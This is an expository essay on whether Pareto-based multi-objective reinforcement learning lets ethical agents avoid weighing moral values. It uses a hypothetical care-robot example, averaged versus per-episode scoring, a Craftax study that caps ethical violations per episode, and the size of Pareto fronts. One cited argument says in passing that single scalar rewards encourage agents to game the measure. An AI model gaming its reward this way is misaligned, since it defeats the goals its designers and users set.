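# Whether Pareto-based ethical agents escape the need to scalarize moral objectives

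## The claim that a Pareto front avoids moral tradeoffs

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains agents, which are programs that choose actions, to pursue several goals at once. Engineers use it for problems such as running a reservoir, where irrigation, power output and flood safety conflict. Some researchers have also proposed it for machine ethics, which tries to build agents whose behaviour people find morally acceptable. An ordinary learning agent maximizes one score, so its designer has to decide in advance how much safety is worth relative to freedom or fairness. A multi-objective agent can keep these values separate and learn a set of behaviours that balance them differently. This set is called the Pareto front if it contains every behaviour for which no available alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another.

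Some researchers write as if a Pareto-based agent never has to weigh its moral values against each other, or can at least postpone the weighing until someone is fit to do it. Critics answer that the agent has to act, that every act strikes a particular balance between those values, and that the weighing has only moved to a later stage. Who is right depends largely on what "the need to scalarize" means, and the literature uses the idea in more than one way.

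### Rewards with more than one number

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do, or with what probability, in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for a little less. Since every policy has a single expected total, the totals rank all the policies, and "the best policy" has a clear meaning.

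Now let the reward be a list of numbers, one per objective. In the standard model, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, lay out in detail, everything else stays as it was. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is the list of rewards at one step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. V(π) is the policy's return vector, which lists its expected total for each objective. Return vectors don't always rank policies as single totals do, because one policy may score higher than another on the first objective and lower on the second.

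In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a care robot looks after a patient who is reluctant to take a prescribed medicine. The robot has two objectives, compliance with treatment and the patient's autonomy, and five policies to choose from.

| Policy | What the robot does | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | Repeats the demand until the patient gives in | 10 | 0 |
| Warn | Describes the dangers of refusing in strong terms | 8 | 3 |
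| Persuade | Gives reasons and answers questions | 7 | 7 |
| Leave | Accepts the refusal and goes away | 0 | 10 |
| Lecture | Talks at length about the duty to obey doctors | 6 | 2 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Persuade dominates Lecture, scoring 7 against 6 on compliance and 7 against 2 on autonomy. Warn also dominates Lecture. Nobody who wants more of both compliance and autonomy has a reason to choose Lecture.

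The other four policies, Insist, Warn, Persuade and Leave, make up the Pareto front. Insist has the most compliance and Leave has the most autonomy, so no policy dominates either of them. Warn has one more point of compliance than Persuade but four fewer points of autonomy. Only Insist has more compliance than Warn, and Insist has no autonomy. Any policy that beats Persuade on one objective does worse on the other. Finding this front didn't require an exchange rate between compliance and autonomy, which is what attracts people to Pareto fronts.

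To choose one of the four policies by calculation, someone has to scalarize, or turn each return vector into a single number. The simplest method, linear weighting, multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, Persuade scores 7, Warn 5.5, and Insist and Leave 5 each. With weights of 0.9 on compliance and 0.1 on autonomy, Insist scores highest, at 9. With 0.2 on compliance and 0.8 on autonomy, Leave scores highest, at 8. Scalarization can also be nonlinear. If the score equals compliance when autonomy is at least 3 and zero otherwise, Warn ranks first with 8, though no linear weights would rank it first. Researchers in the field call any function that scalarizes returns, linear or not, a utility function.

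### The case for keeping the values apart

The orthodox position is that a single number is enough to represent an agent's goals. Roijers and colleagues trace it to the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, which holds that maximizing a single cumulative reward captures all that people mean by goals and purposes. Sutton and three co-authors later extended the idea to intelligence in general in "Reward is Enough". They held that if an agent has several objectives, a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

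Peter Vamplew, of Federation University Australia, has argued against this for years with various co-authors. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) observes that ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. It argues that maximizing expected utility, in its usual form, gives such decisions too little support, and proposes combining vector utilities with non-linear rules for choosing actions. The paper also shows that the frameworks can be expressed as utility functions. Its criticism applies to one way of combining values, and it does not claim that an agent can avoid combining them altogether.

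Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the moral case more fully in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Sutton's group. They point out that philosophers disagree about a wide range of ethical questions, that moral intuitions differ between political parties, and that basic values differ across cultures. Whoever writes the reward for an AI system therefore cannot expect to get it right, "especially not in one go". The engineers who usually write it are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and may not bear responsibility for what the system does. Priorities also change while a system is in use.

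The paper proposes a cycle called review and adjust. The agent first computes a set of policies that covers all possible utility functions, then carries out the one that best fits its current utility function. An overseer reviews the outcome and can change the utility function, the set of policies or the list of objectives. When the agent is too uncertain which tradeoff people would want, it should hand the decision back to them or shut down safely. The paper's example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. If the parrot flies straight at the machinery, there is no time to ask, so the system has to act first and report afterwards. A utility function still selects the policy in this scheme, but it can be changed easily, and the agent can explain afterwards which tradeoff it made.

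The more recent version of the argument concerns pluralism, the aim of serving people whose values differ. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes leaving the final choice of policy until the system is running. Stakeholders might choose directly, or by consultation or vote, and the system can switch policies without retraining when their preferences change. The paper describes an agent by Harland and colleagues that works this way with a single user. It learns a Pareto set, picks a policy, and observes the user's reaction. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of what the user wants, and picks again. This agent is less committed to a particular tradeoff than one with fixed weights, but at every moment it still acts on some tradeoff, chosen using its current model of the user.

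In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field from an ethical perspective, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon also write that access to the whole front lets a system adapt to changes in the user's preferences while making "minimal assumptions" about the utility function. But they find that most algorithms do not address which policy to pick from the front. The user must then choose, which may be hard, especially with more than three objectives, because the front is no longer easy to draw.

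In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue for agents with stable good dispositions. They object that combining diverse moral considerations into a single reward hides tradeoffs and encourages agents to game the measure. They think Pareto sets suit ethics better because conflicts between values stay explicit. But they call the choice of a policy from the set "fundamentally underdetermined" because moral objectives and moral theories typically lack a common scale.

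If the care robot's autonomy scale runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 and nothing else changes, the Pareto front stays the same, because dominance depends only on which numbers are larger. But equal weights, which used to select Persuade, now select Leave, with a score of 50 against 38.5. "Equal weight" has no meaning until someone fixes the units, and no fact about the robot or the patient determines which units are right. Ghasemi and Crowley end by asking whether agents can use all these ethical mechanisms without eventually reducing the guidance to a single scalar reward. They suggest that if agents cannot, the fault may lie in the structure of standard reinforcement learning.

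The same group has since taken the opposite approach, choosing a non-linear utility function before training. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals or cutting down too many trees helps the player. Their function counts the game score only while an episode, one complete run of the game, stays within a set limit on ethical violations. They state that they chose the moral parameters by hand. With a limit of one violation, the agent averaged 1.04 violations in its worst tenth of episodes. An agent trained on linear weights averaged 2.20, with about the same average game score.

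This is good evidence that a tradeoff fixed in advance need not be crude. It is less relevant to the pluralist's worry, because the experimenters supplied the ethics and nobody in the experiment disputed the budget.

Newer work still treats the Pareto front as the alternative to premature compression. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) rejects the assumption that conflicting values can be linearly compressed, and defines multi-objective alignment as approximating the Pareto frontier rather than finding a single static solution. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for learning many policies on non-moral grounds, because the preferred tradeoff is typically unpredictable and can change. For example, a walking robot should hurry when energy is plentiful and step carefully when it is short. This reason is sound, but someone could accept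 it and still believe that exactly one tradeoff is right at any given moment.

### The utility-based view

Many of the people who build Pareto-based methods hold what Roijers and colleagues call the utility-based view. On this view, before an agent acts, someone selects a policy by reducing its return vector to a single number. This step may be "implicit and hidden", perhaps in the user's thinking, but it always happens. The Pareto front is then a shortlist for a user whose utility function the designer does not yet know.

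The shortlist should be the Pareto front if the designer knows only that the user's utility rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. A dominated policy can never be such a user's favourite, because the policy that dominates it scores higher. The designer can therefore discard Lecture, which is dominated, but cannot safely discard any policy on the front. Roijers and colleagues point to a family of increasing utility functions that includes, for each policy on the front, a function that ranks it first. Discarding Warn would mean assuming that the user does not have a utility function that ranks Warn first.

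If the designer knows more about the user, the shortlist can shrink. For example, Warn can be dropped if the user's utility is a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues hold that the right set of policies follows from what is known about the user, and that the front is the right set only when very little is known. They disagree with what they call the axiomatic approach, which takes the front as the solution by definition.

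Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which it makes sense to keep the objectives separate. In the first, a public transport system has to balance travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Scalarization is impossible during planning but trivial once the price is known, so planners can compute a set of policies in advance and use each day's price to pick one. In the second, the city could speed up its trains by building a line across a beautiful view. No one can say what the view is worth, and the decision belongs to a committee whose members disagree, so the method produces a set of policies and the committee chooses one. Roijers and colleagues add that people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to set weights for hypothetical ones. In the third, the utility function is known from the start but is non-linear, so using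 it to combine the objectives into a single reward produces a problem that standard algorithms handle badly.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extend the list to cover agents that learn a user's preferences by asking, preferences that drift over time, and the review-and-adjust cycle. They also give the most practical account of what goes wrong when engineers fix a single reward beforehand. The engineers adjust the reward until the agent's behaviour seems acceptable, which may be far from the best available. They also guess at the preferences of the people who ought to be deciding, such as a government in the case of a reservoir. A single reward also makes decisions harder to explain. A single-reward robot that smashed a vase would explain that swerving would have lowered value by 3.451 units. A multi-objective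 robot could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percent, so the owner could dispute either that estimate or the priority given to the dog.

None of these complaints is about having a utility function. According to Hayes and colleagues, the utility function is explicit when the daily price selects the transport plan, and it "remains implicit in the decision taken" when a committee does. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) states that in any decision problem, the agent should always aim to maximise the user's utility. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to single-objective problems.

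*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the utility-based approach is more prevalent, but objects that it requires designers to know the utility function beforehand and write it in closed form. This objection is fair against methods that assume a weighted sum, but has less force against the committee case, where the designer assumes only that more of each objective is better.

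Vamplew, the most persistent advocate of vector rewards in ethics, co-authored both the Roijers survey and the Hayes guide. Vamplew therefore accepts their premise that someone scalarizes before the agent acts, so advocates of vector rewards cannot mean that a Pareto front avoids scalarization itself.

### What "needing to scalarize" can mean

An agent might need to do three separate things, and it can avoid one while still having to do the others.

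One way to scalarize is to fix a tradeoff before training. A designer who puts a weight of 0.9 on compliance and trains the care robot on the weighted sum gets a single policy, under which the robot insists. If the hospital later decides that patients deserve more say, someone has to change the weights and train again. A robot that has learned all four policies on the front can switch without retraining. Most of the praise for fronts, from the parrot in the factory to the voting stakeholders, is for avoiding a commitment to one tradeoff before training.

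Choosing a policy from a Pareto front requires a tradeoff, because the robot can follow only one policy at a time. If it chooses Persuade, it gives up three points of compliance compared with Insist and three points of autonomy compared with Leave. A formula, a vote, or the patient's own request might determine the choice. On the utility-based view, each of these is scalarization, even if no one writes the function down. Others deny that a single choice commits the chooser to any exchange rate. If they are right, an agent could pick from a front without scalarizing in any interesting sense.

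The last is to behave over time as if one tradeoff governed everything. Suppose the robot visits two patients whose circumstances are alike in every relevant way, so it has the same options each time. It insists with one and leaves the other alone. Under linear weights, Insist ranks first only if compliance has a weight of at least 0.7, and Leave ranks first only if that weight is at most 0.3, so no single set of weights fits both visits. The robot could be seen as keeping its values free of any fixed tradeoff, or as treating like cases differently for no reason. Another robot could have learned the same front but choose Persuade both times. Its choices would fit every compliance weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so an observer could describe it as maximizing a weighted sum even if nobody had ever given it one.

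## What keeping many policies postpones and what it has already settled

A robot that has learned every policy on the front can wait for information before choosing a tradeoff. Suppose the designer of the care robot believes that linear weights suit the hospital but doesn't yet know which ones. The weight on compliance will be either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the rest goes to autonomy.

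| Policy | Score at compliance weight 0.8 | Score at compliance weight 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Warn | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Persuade | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If the designer has to commit today, the best choice is Persuade, which scores 7 under either weight. If the robot keeps all four policies until somebody announces the weight, it can insist at 0.8 and leave at 0.2, and it scores 8 both times. Waiting is worth one point. The same reasoning applies to any set of policies and any uncertain weights w:

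E[max_π w·V(π)] ≥ max_π E[w·V(π)]

Here w·V(π) is the weighted sum for policy π, and E averages over the weights that might turn out to be right. On the left-hand side, the policy is chosen after the weights are known, and on the right-hand side, it is chosen before. The two sides are equal only if one policy is best under every set of weights that might turn out to be right.

The robot loses the extra point if it learns the weight too late. If it meets its patient while the weight is still uncertain, it should persuade, and it then scores 7, the same as if it had never learned another policy. An unreliable report of the weight may not help either. If a nurse reports the weight and is right with probability q, a robot that acts on the report can expect 8q + 2(1 − q), which is more than 7 only when q is above 5/6. If the nurse is right four times in five, the robot should ignore the report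 and persuade.

Switching policies may also be expensive and disruptive. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine can take more than ten years to build and governments change in the meantime. A new government can pick a different plan from a set that planners computed in advance. But it then has to pay for winding down one production line and starting another, and it has to retrain personnel. Its forces may also be unbalanced during the change.

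Somebody also has to supply the weight. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn it from the people concerned. People compare pairs of behaviours, saying which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm then sorts people into groups with similar priorities and learns a set of linear weights and a policy for each group. The robot could use this to learn what a patient's group wants, but the method doesn't settle whose weights count when one action affects members of several groups.

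Examining several policies can help even when no new information is expected. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a transmission part that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study trained a controller on a single reward and got acceptable results. The later study examined policies from several utility functions and found some that were better than the original.

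### Decisions that come before the front

Keeping all four policies postpones setting an exchange rate between compliance and autonomy, but the decision to score the robot only on those two objectives has already been made.

Suppose the hospital adds a third objective, respect for medical authority, on which Lecture scores 9, Warn 5, Insist 4, Persuade 3 and Leave 0. Lecture's return vector is now (6, 2, 9). Persuade and Warn no longer dominate it, because both score lower on the new objective, so Lecture returns to the front. Any policy that scores higher than all the others on a new objective will be on the front, however badly it does elsewhere. Removing an objective can take policies off the front. If the designer had listed only compliance, the front would contain only Insist.

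Leaving out respect for authority is a moral judgment, though one many people would welcome. It has the same effect as giving that objective a weight of zero in every utility function anyone might later apply. If the robot never learned to lecture, a hospital that values deference can't recover that policy by changing the weights.

An objective can also contain a tradeoff. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split the objective in two, one for overall pollution and one for pollution in sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. Before the split, the pollution objective was a weighted sum that gave a gram of exhaust near the school the same weight as a gram anywhere else. Nobody could have found this weighting by inspecting the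 Pareto front.

Changing an objective's units does not affect which policies are on the Pareto front, but changing what the objective measures may. Leave scores 10 on autonomy if autonomy means freedom from pressure, but it might score only 4 if autonomy means an informed choice, because the patient hears nothing about the medicine. Persuade, at (7, 7), would then dominate Leave, at (0, 4). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn these measurements from people's comparisons, which leaves less for the designer to specify. However, they take the list of values as given and assume a near-consensus on what each value means, citing medicine as a domain where such agreement exists. Two doctors who disagree about whether Leave respects autonomy would not fit that assumption, even if they gave autonomy the same weight.

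Discounting can change the Pareto front even when the objectives stay the same. Suppose two policies score equally on autonomy. Pressing the patient brings 5 points of compliance today, while explaining the treatment brings 8 points at the next visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain is worth 7.2, so explaining dominates, but with a factor of 0.5 it is worth only 4, so pressing dominates. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use no discount by default and suggest one for cases where people want to prioritize the short term. When rewards stand for moral values, it is right to treat discounting as a choice about priorities, although engineers often choose the factor for technical reasons.

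The designer also decides which policies to allow. Hayes and colleagues make this a separate step, before working out which set of policies to compute. They note that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, and that no water authority should accept a policy with some chance of emptying the reservoir onto a town. In the care-robot example, the designer must decide whether the robot may mix policies. If it insists on half of its visits and persuades on the other half, chosen at random, it averages (8.5, 3.5). That dominates Warn, at (8, 3), so allowing the mix removes Warn from the front.

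### Averages and single episodes

Each visit is an episode in which the robot either insists, with totals of (10, 0), or persuades, with totals of (7, 7). The mix averages 8.5 points of compliance and 3.5 of autonomy, but no patient experiences those totals on a single visit. Whether the mix improves on Warn depends on whether the average or each visit matters.

Let G be the list of totals for one episode, which varies with chance, and let u be a utility function. Researchers use two ways to score a policy:

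Scoring the average (SER): u(E[G])

Averaging the scores (ESR): E[u(G)]

SER stands for "scalarised expected returns" and ESR for "expected scalarised returns". We can compare two visits under each policy using the earlier utility function that counts compliance only when autonomy is at least 3.

| Policy | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Average totals | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of Insist and Persuade | (10, 0) | (7, 7) | (8.5, 3.5) | 8.5 | 3.5 |
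| Warn | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | 8 | 8 |

SER favours the mix, because the second patient's autonomy makes up for the first patient's lack of it. ESR favours Warn, because the visit with no autonomy scores zero whatever happens to another patient. With linear weights, the two methods always give the same score. At equal weights, for example, the mix scores 6 under both.

The return vector V(π) is E[G], an average over episodes, so comparing policies by their return vectors already lets good episodes offset bad ones. Using the Pareto front therefore assumes that a higher *average* of each objective is better, although people often describe the assumption as only that more of each objective is better. The user in this example wants more of both objectives, but the front with mixing leaves out that user's best policy.

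Chance in the world causes the same problem even without mixing. Röpke's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), describes a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. Treatment A scores (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always scores (0.45, 0.45). A's average is (0.5, 0.5), so on average it dominates B. But A's product is always zero, while B's is about 0.2, so a patient who undergoes the treatment once should choose B.

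Examples like these also exist for utility functions less odd than those in which one objective counts for nothing without the other. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives a one-step example in which utility rises whenever either objective rises. The best single action under ESR has average rewards of (0.4, 0.4) and a score of about 1.26. Two other actions score only 1 each, but an equal mix of them has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate those of the best action.

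Which method is right depends on the problem. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer who doesn't mind a late arrival if early ones make up for it, so SER fits. The other pays a fine for each late arrival, so each journey has to succeed by itself and ESR fits. *AETDICE* (2026) also treats the two as different decision-making contexts, and adds that utility functions under SER are typically concave, which rewards balance between the average totals, while ESR doesn't restrict them in this way.

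Other concerns fit neither pattern. SER depends only on averages and ESR only on expected utilities, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that neither can therefore express the kind of diverse behaviour its method aims for. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point to harms that arise within a single step. Many light bumps in a car don't add up to the injury from one hard crash, so the utility function should apply to each impact before they are summed. They also argue that one problem can involve several timescales. A toxic substance can injure a worker through one large dose, the total over a month, or years of small exposures.

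The researchers simulated a company that assigns three workers of different skill to three tasks of different toxicity over 30-day episodes. Under ESR, the agent rotated the workers so that each one's monthly dose stayed near the limit, although some daily doses exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, it protected the two more skilled workers and left the third exposed to the harm. With all three timescales combined, the agent gave the third worker the most toxic task even more often. The researchers conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need that someone looking only at the monthly totals might have missed.

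The experiment is a small proof of concept. Each method used its own learning algorithm, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms. Still, all the methods worked with the same list of doses, and changing when the utility function was applied coincided with a large difference in who got hurt.

### An experiment with violations that do not average out

Singh and colleagues built their Craftax study around the gap between averages and episodes. Their reasoning was that an animal killed in one episode is not restored by good conduct in another. They gave the agents a two-part reward, made up of the game's own score and a penalty for each step with a violation, and they set up three dilemmas:

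- **No Killing:** cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can farm instead.
- **Sustainability:** wood is valuable, but every unit beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature is a violation if it was more than five tiles away.

The study compared four training methods. One subtracts penalties from the score and, in some versions, ends the episode after too many violations. A weight sweep trains a separate agent on each of five linear weights. A Lagrangian method caps the average number of violations per episode and adjusts the penalty during training until the agent meets the cap. The ESR method uses the non-linear utility function described earlier, with a budget of violations for each episode. With three random seeds per configuration, plus controls, the study included 183 training runs of a billion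 game steps each.

Without ethical training, the agent scored about 37 points and killed an animal in 95% of No Killing episodes. Every method could bring violations close to zero, but this lowered the score by five or six points. On a plot of average score against average violations, all four methods lay along the same front. Singh and colleagues had expected this because average violations add up over steps, so a linear penalty of the right size can reach the same averages as the ESR method.

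They then looked at how the violations were spread, using No Killing agents with similar average scores and about 2,400 episodes for each.

| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weight sweep | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

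The large contrast with the weight-sweep agent is partly misleading. That agent committed 0.0030 violations per step, compared with 0.0017 for the ESR agent, so some of its bad episodes reflect a higher average, which an ordinary Pareto front would show. The Lagrangian agent is a better comparison because it had almost the same score as the ESR agent and committed 0.0016 violations per step. These two agents still differ in a way the averages don't show, but the difference is small. The Lagrangian agent went over budget in about one episode in 77, and the ESR agent in one in 250.

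Raising the ESR agent's budget to two or four violations didn't improve its average score, but the worst tenth of episodes rose to 1.50 and 2.10 violations, respectively. The ESR agent could also observe its running totals, which the ordinary weight-sweep agents could not. Linear agents given the same information still had worst episodes close to those of ordinary linear agents, which suggests that the utility function explains the ESR agent's success.

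The other dilemmas provide weaker evidence. On Sustainability, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the ESR agent and 3.73 for the nearest Lagrangian agent, but one training run collapsed and the ESR agent had little incentive to use its budget. Proportional Force tested very little, because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance. Its measure is also questionable, because violations depend on distance regardless of threat, so an agent commits one even when it kills a distant archer who is shooting at it.

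Singh and colleagues also tried fitting a utility function to comparisons between episodes, using their own rule to generate the comparisons. On Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation, and at high game scores the fitted function gave three violations a higher utility than one. Anyone who later tries to learn the utility function from an agent's past behaviour could have the same problem with harms the agent has not yet caused.

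The ESR agent still killed an animal in about half of its No Killing episodes because its budget allowed one killing. Judging each episode separately prevents a good episode from offsetting a bad one, but someone still has to decide how bad an episode is allowed to be.

### Fronts over whole distributions

A designer could make the hidden difference visible by adding an objective, such as the share of episodes that go over budget. More generally, E[u(G)] is an average of one number per episode, so the designer can add it to the return vector like any other objective. Röpke, as well as Mertens and colleagues, cites a theoretical result that SER can reproduce every ranking of policies that ESR can produce. But to add the budget objective, the designer has to know the budget before computing the front, which is the sort of commitment the front was supposed to postpone.

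Röpke proposes keeping more information about each policy instead. This work first appeared in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), by Röpke and colleagues. It compares policies by the full distribution of their totals. For a policy π and any list of cut-offs v, let

F_π(v) = the probability that every total in G is at or below its cut-off in v

A low value of F is good because it means poor outcomes are unlikely. One policy distributionally dominates another if its F is no higher than the other's at any v and its distribution is strictly better for at least one objective taken alone. The policies that no other policy dominates in this sense form the distributional undominated set.

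Warn stays in this set because the mix of Insist and Persuade does not dominate it, even though the mix has better averages. With cut-offs of 10 for compliance and 0 for autonomy, the mix has an F of one half, compared with zero for Warn, because half of the mix's visits leave the patient with no autonomy.

Röpke proves that the distributional set always contains the Pareto front. With two objectives, it also contains the best policies under ESR for users who value a gain on one objective no more when the other is high than when it is low. This second result does not cover the patient in the treatment example, who values comfort more when the treatment works. It also does not cover a user who counts compliance only when autonomy is high enough, or one who shares the budget rule of Singh and colleagues. The result therefore leaves out some of the moral views that make single episodes important.

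Outside this class, as Röpke acknowledges, a user who wants more of everything can still prefer a policy even though another distributionally dominates it. Under the stricter definition of dominance that is standard in probability theory, no such user would prefer a dominated policy. Röpke learned of this definition only after completing the original work, and keeps the weaker test because it is much easier to compute and leaves fewer policies to choose from.

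The set can still be useful where the theorem doesn't apply. In a case study on a randomly generated problem with two objectives, Röpke considered two users the theorem doesn't cover. One user's utility was the product of the two totals, and the other's was the smaller total. For the first user, the best policy on the Pareto front had an expected utility of 34.87, while a policy outside the front reached 49.59. That same policy was also best for the second user, with an expected utility of 6.49 compared with 5.37 for the best policy on the front.

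But a distributional set is slow to learn and hard to choose from. In Röpke's smallest test problems, with five states and two actions, the set held 13 policies on average and took just over a minute to learn. With 15 states and four actions, it held 639 and took about 17 hours. Only 3.4% of those policies were on the ordinary Pareto front. Röpke also defines a smaller set that drops any policy dominated by a random mixture of others, but in the largest problems this set still kept about half of the policies.

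## How large Pareto fronts become

The care robot's front has four policies, few enough for a hospital committee to discuss in an afternoon. Most agents have longer tasks, and representing ethics adequately may require more than two objectives. Longer tasks and additional objectives can each make the front too large to list.

### Longer tasks

Suppose an agent hands out benefits in n steps. It has 1 unit to give at the first step, and the amount doubles at each later step. At every step it gives all the units to one of two objectives. With three steps, it has eight possible plans, which give the first objective 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 units and the second objective the rest. Every extra unit for one objective leaves one less for the other, so none of the eight plans dominates another. With n steps there are 2^n plans, all with different return vectors and all on the Pareto front. Ten steps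 give 1,024 plans and twenty give 1,048,576.

The result depends on the doubling. If the agent had one unit at every step, ten steps would still allow 1,024 plans, but these would have only eleven different return vectors. The agent would lose nothing by keeping one plan for each vector, so a long task can have a small front. But Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, say that exponential size is typical of many reasonable problems. They add that even checking whether a given solution is on the front is NP-hard for a problem as simple as finding a short path through a network with two objectives, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

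### More objectives

Adding objectives tends to enlarge the Pareto front because each option has more chances to beat each rival at something. Suppose n options have random, independent scores on d objectives, and let A(n, d) be the expected number of undominated options. With one objective, only the top scorer is undominated, so A(n, 1) = 1.

With more objectives, line the options up from best to worst on the last one. Only the k − 1 options ahead of the k-th option can dominate it, and they already beat it on the last objective. The k-th option is therefore undominated if none of them also beats it on all the other d − 1 objectives. On those objectives it is an ordinary member of a random group of k. Such a group has A(k, d − 1) undominated members on average, so the k-th option is one of them with probability A(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up these probabilities gives

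A(n, d) = A(1, d − 1)/1 + A(2, d − 1)/2 + … + A(n, d − 1)/n

This recursion goes back to a 1978 paper by Jon Bentley and colleagues. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, state it as a formula for the chance that a given option is undominated. For 1,000 options and two objectives, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5.

| Objectives | Expected number undominated, out of 1,000 |
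|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |

Only the order of the scores matters, so the figures are the same for any continuous distribution of scores. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that as the number of options n becomes very large, a typical option is almost certainly undominated if the number of objectives grows faster than the natural logarithm of n, and almost certainly dominated if it grows slower. With 1,000 options, the front passes half of them between seven and eight objectives, close to the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9.

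With twenty objectives, dominance almost vanishes among a thousand random options. The probability that one option beats another on all twenty is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A thousand options form 999,000 ordered pairs, so we should expect about one case of dominance among them. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, show that the turning point generally comes when the number of objectives is about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 20 for a thousand options. Well above that threshold, practically no options are dominated.

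Moral objectives are unlikely to be independent. If two of them always rank the options in the same order, adding the second leaves the front unchanged. If they conflict, the front gets larger. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) reports that when the scores of an option cannot add up to more than a fixed total and the options are spread evenly below this limit, the front grows roughly like n^(1 − 1/d), much faster than under independence. For 1,000 options, about 55 are undominated with two objectives and 242 with three, compared with 7.5 and 29 in the table. If the scores of every option add up to exactly the limit, as in the doubling task, no option dominates another. Designers have most reason to keep two values separate when the values conflict, so the table may well understate how large fronts become in ethics.

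Data from simulated robots also loosely suggest that Pareto fronts grow with the number of objectives. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* counts the undominated runs in a set of expert recordings. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 223 with two objectives and 8,945 with three. But another robot with two objectives has 2,055, so the size of the front also depends on other factors.

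### Approximate fronts

An agent may not need every policy on the front if many of them are nearly alike. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis define an approximate front with tolerance ε as a set that contains, for every available solution, one whose scores, multiplied by 1 + ε, are at least as high on every objective.

In the twenty-step doubling task, ten plans are enough to represent more than a million within a tolerance of 10%. The task's 1,048,575 units divide exactly into eleven shares of 95,325, and the agent can keep the plans that give the first objective one share, two shares, and so on up to ten. For example, the plan that gives the first objective everything can be replaced by the one that gives it ten elevenths, because increasing ten elevenths by 10% gives the whole. A tolerance of 1% would need only about a hundred plans.

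Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that a fairly small approximate front exists for a very wide class of problems. They divide each objective's range into strips, with the top of each strip 1 + ε times its bottom. The strips cut the space of possible scores into cells, and it is enough to keep one solution from each cell that contains part of the front. If scores run from 1 to 100, a tolerance of 10% takes 49 strips per objective and a tolerance of 1% takes 463. Larger problems can have exponentially wider ranges of scores, but the number of strips grows only with the logarithm of the range. For a fixed number of objectives, the size of the approximate front is therefore polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.

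Approximation handles long tasks well but many objectives much less well, because the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 49 strips per objective, two objectives make 2,401 cells and ten make about 8 × 10^16. These are upper limits, and most of the cells would be empty, but a limit that large doesn't help someone choosing among a thousand options.

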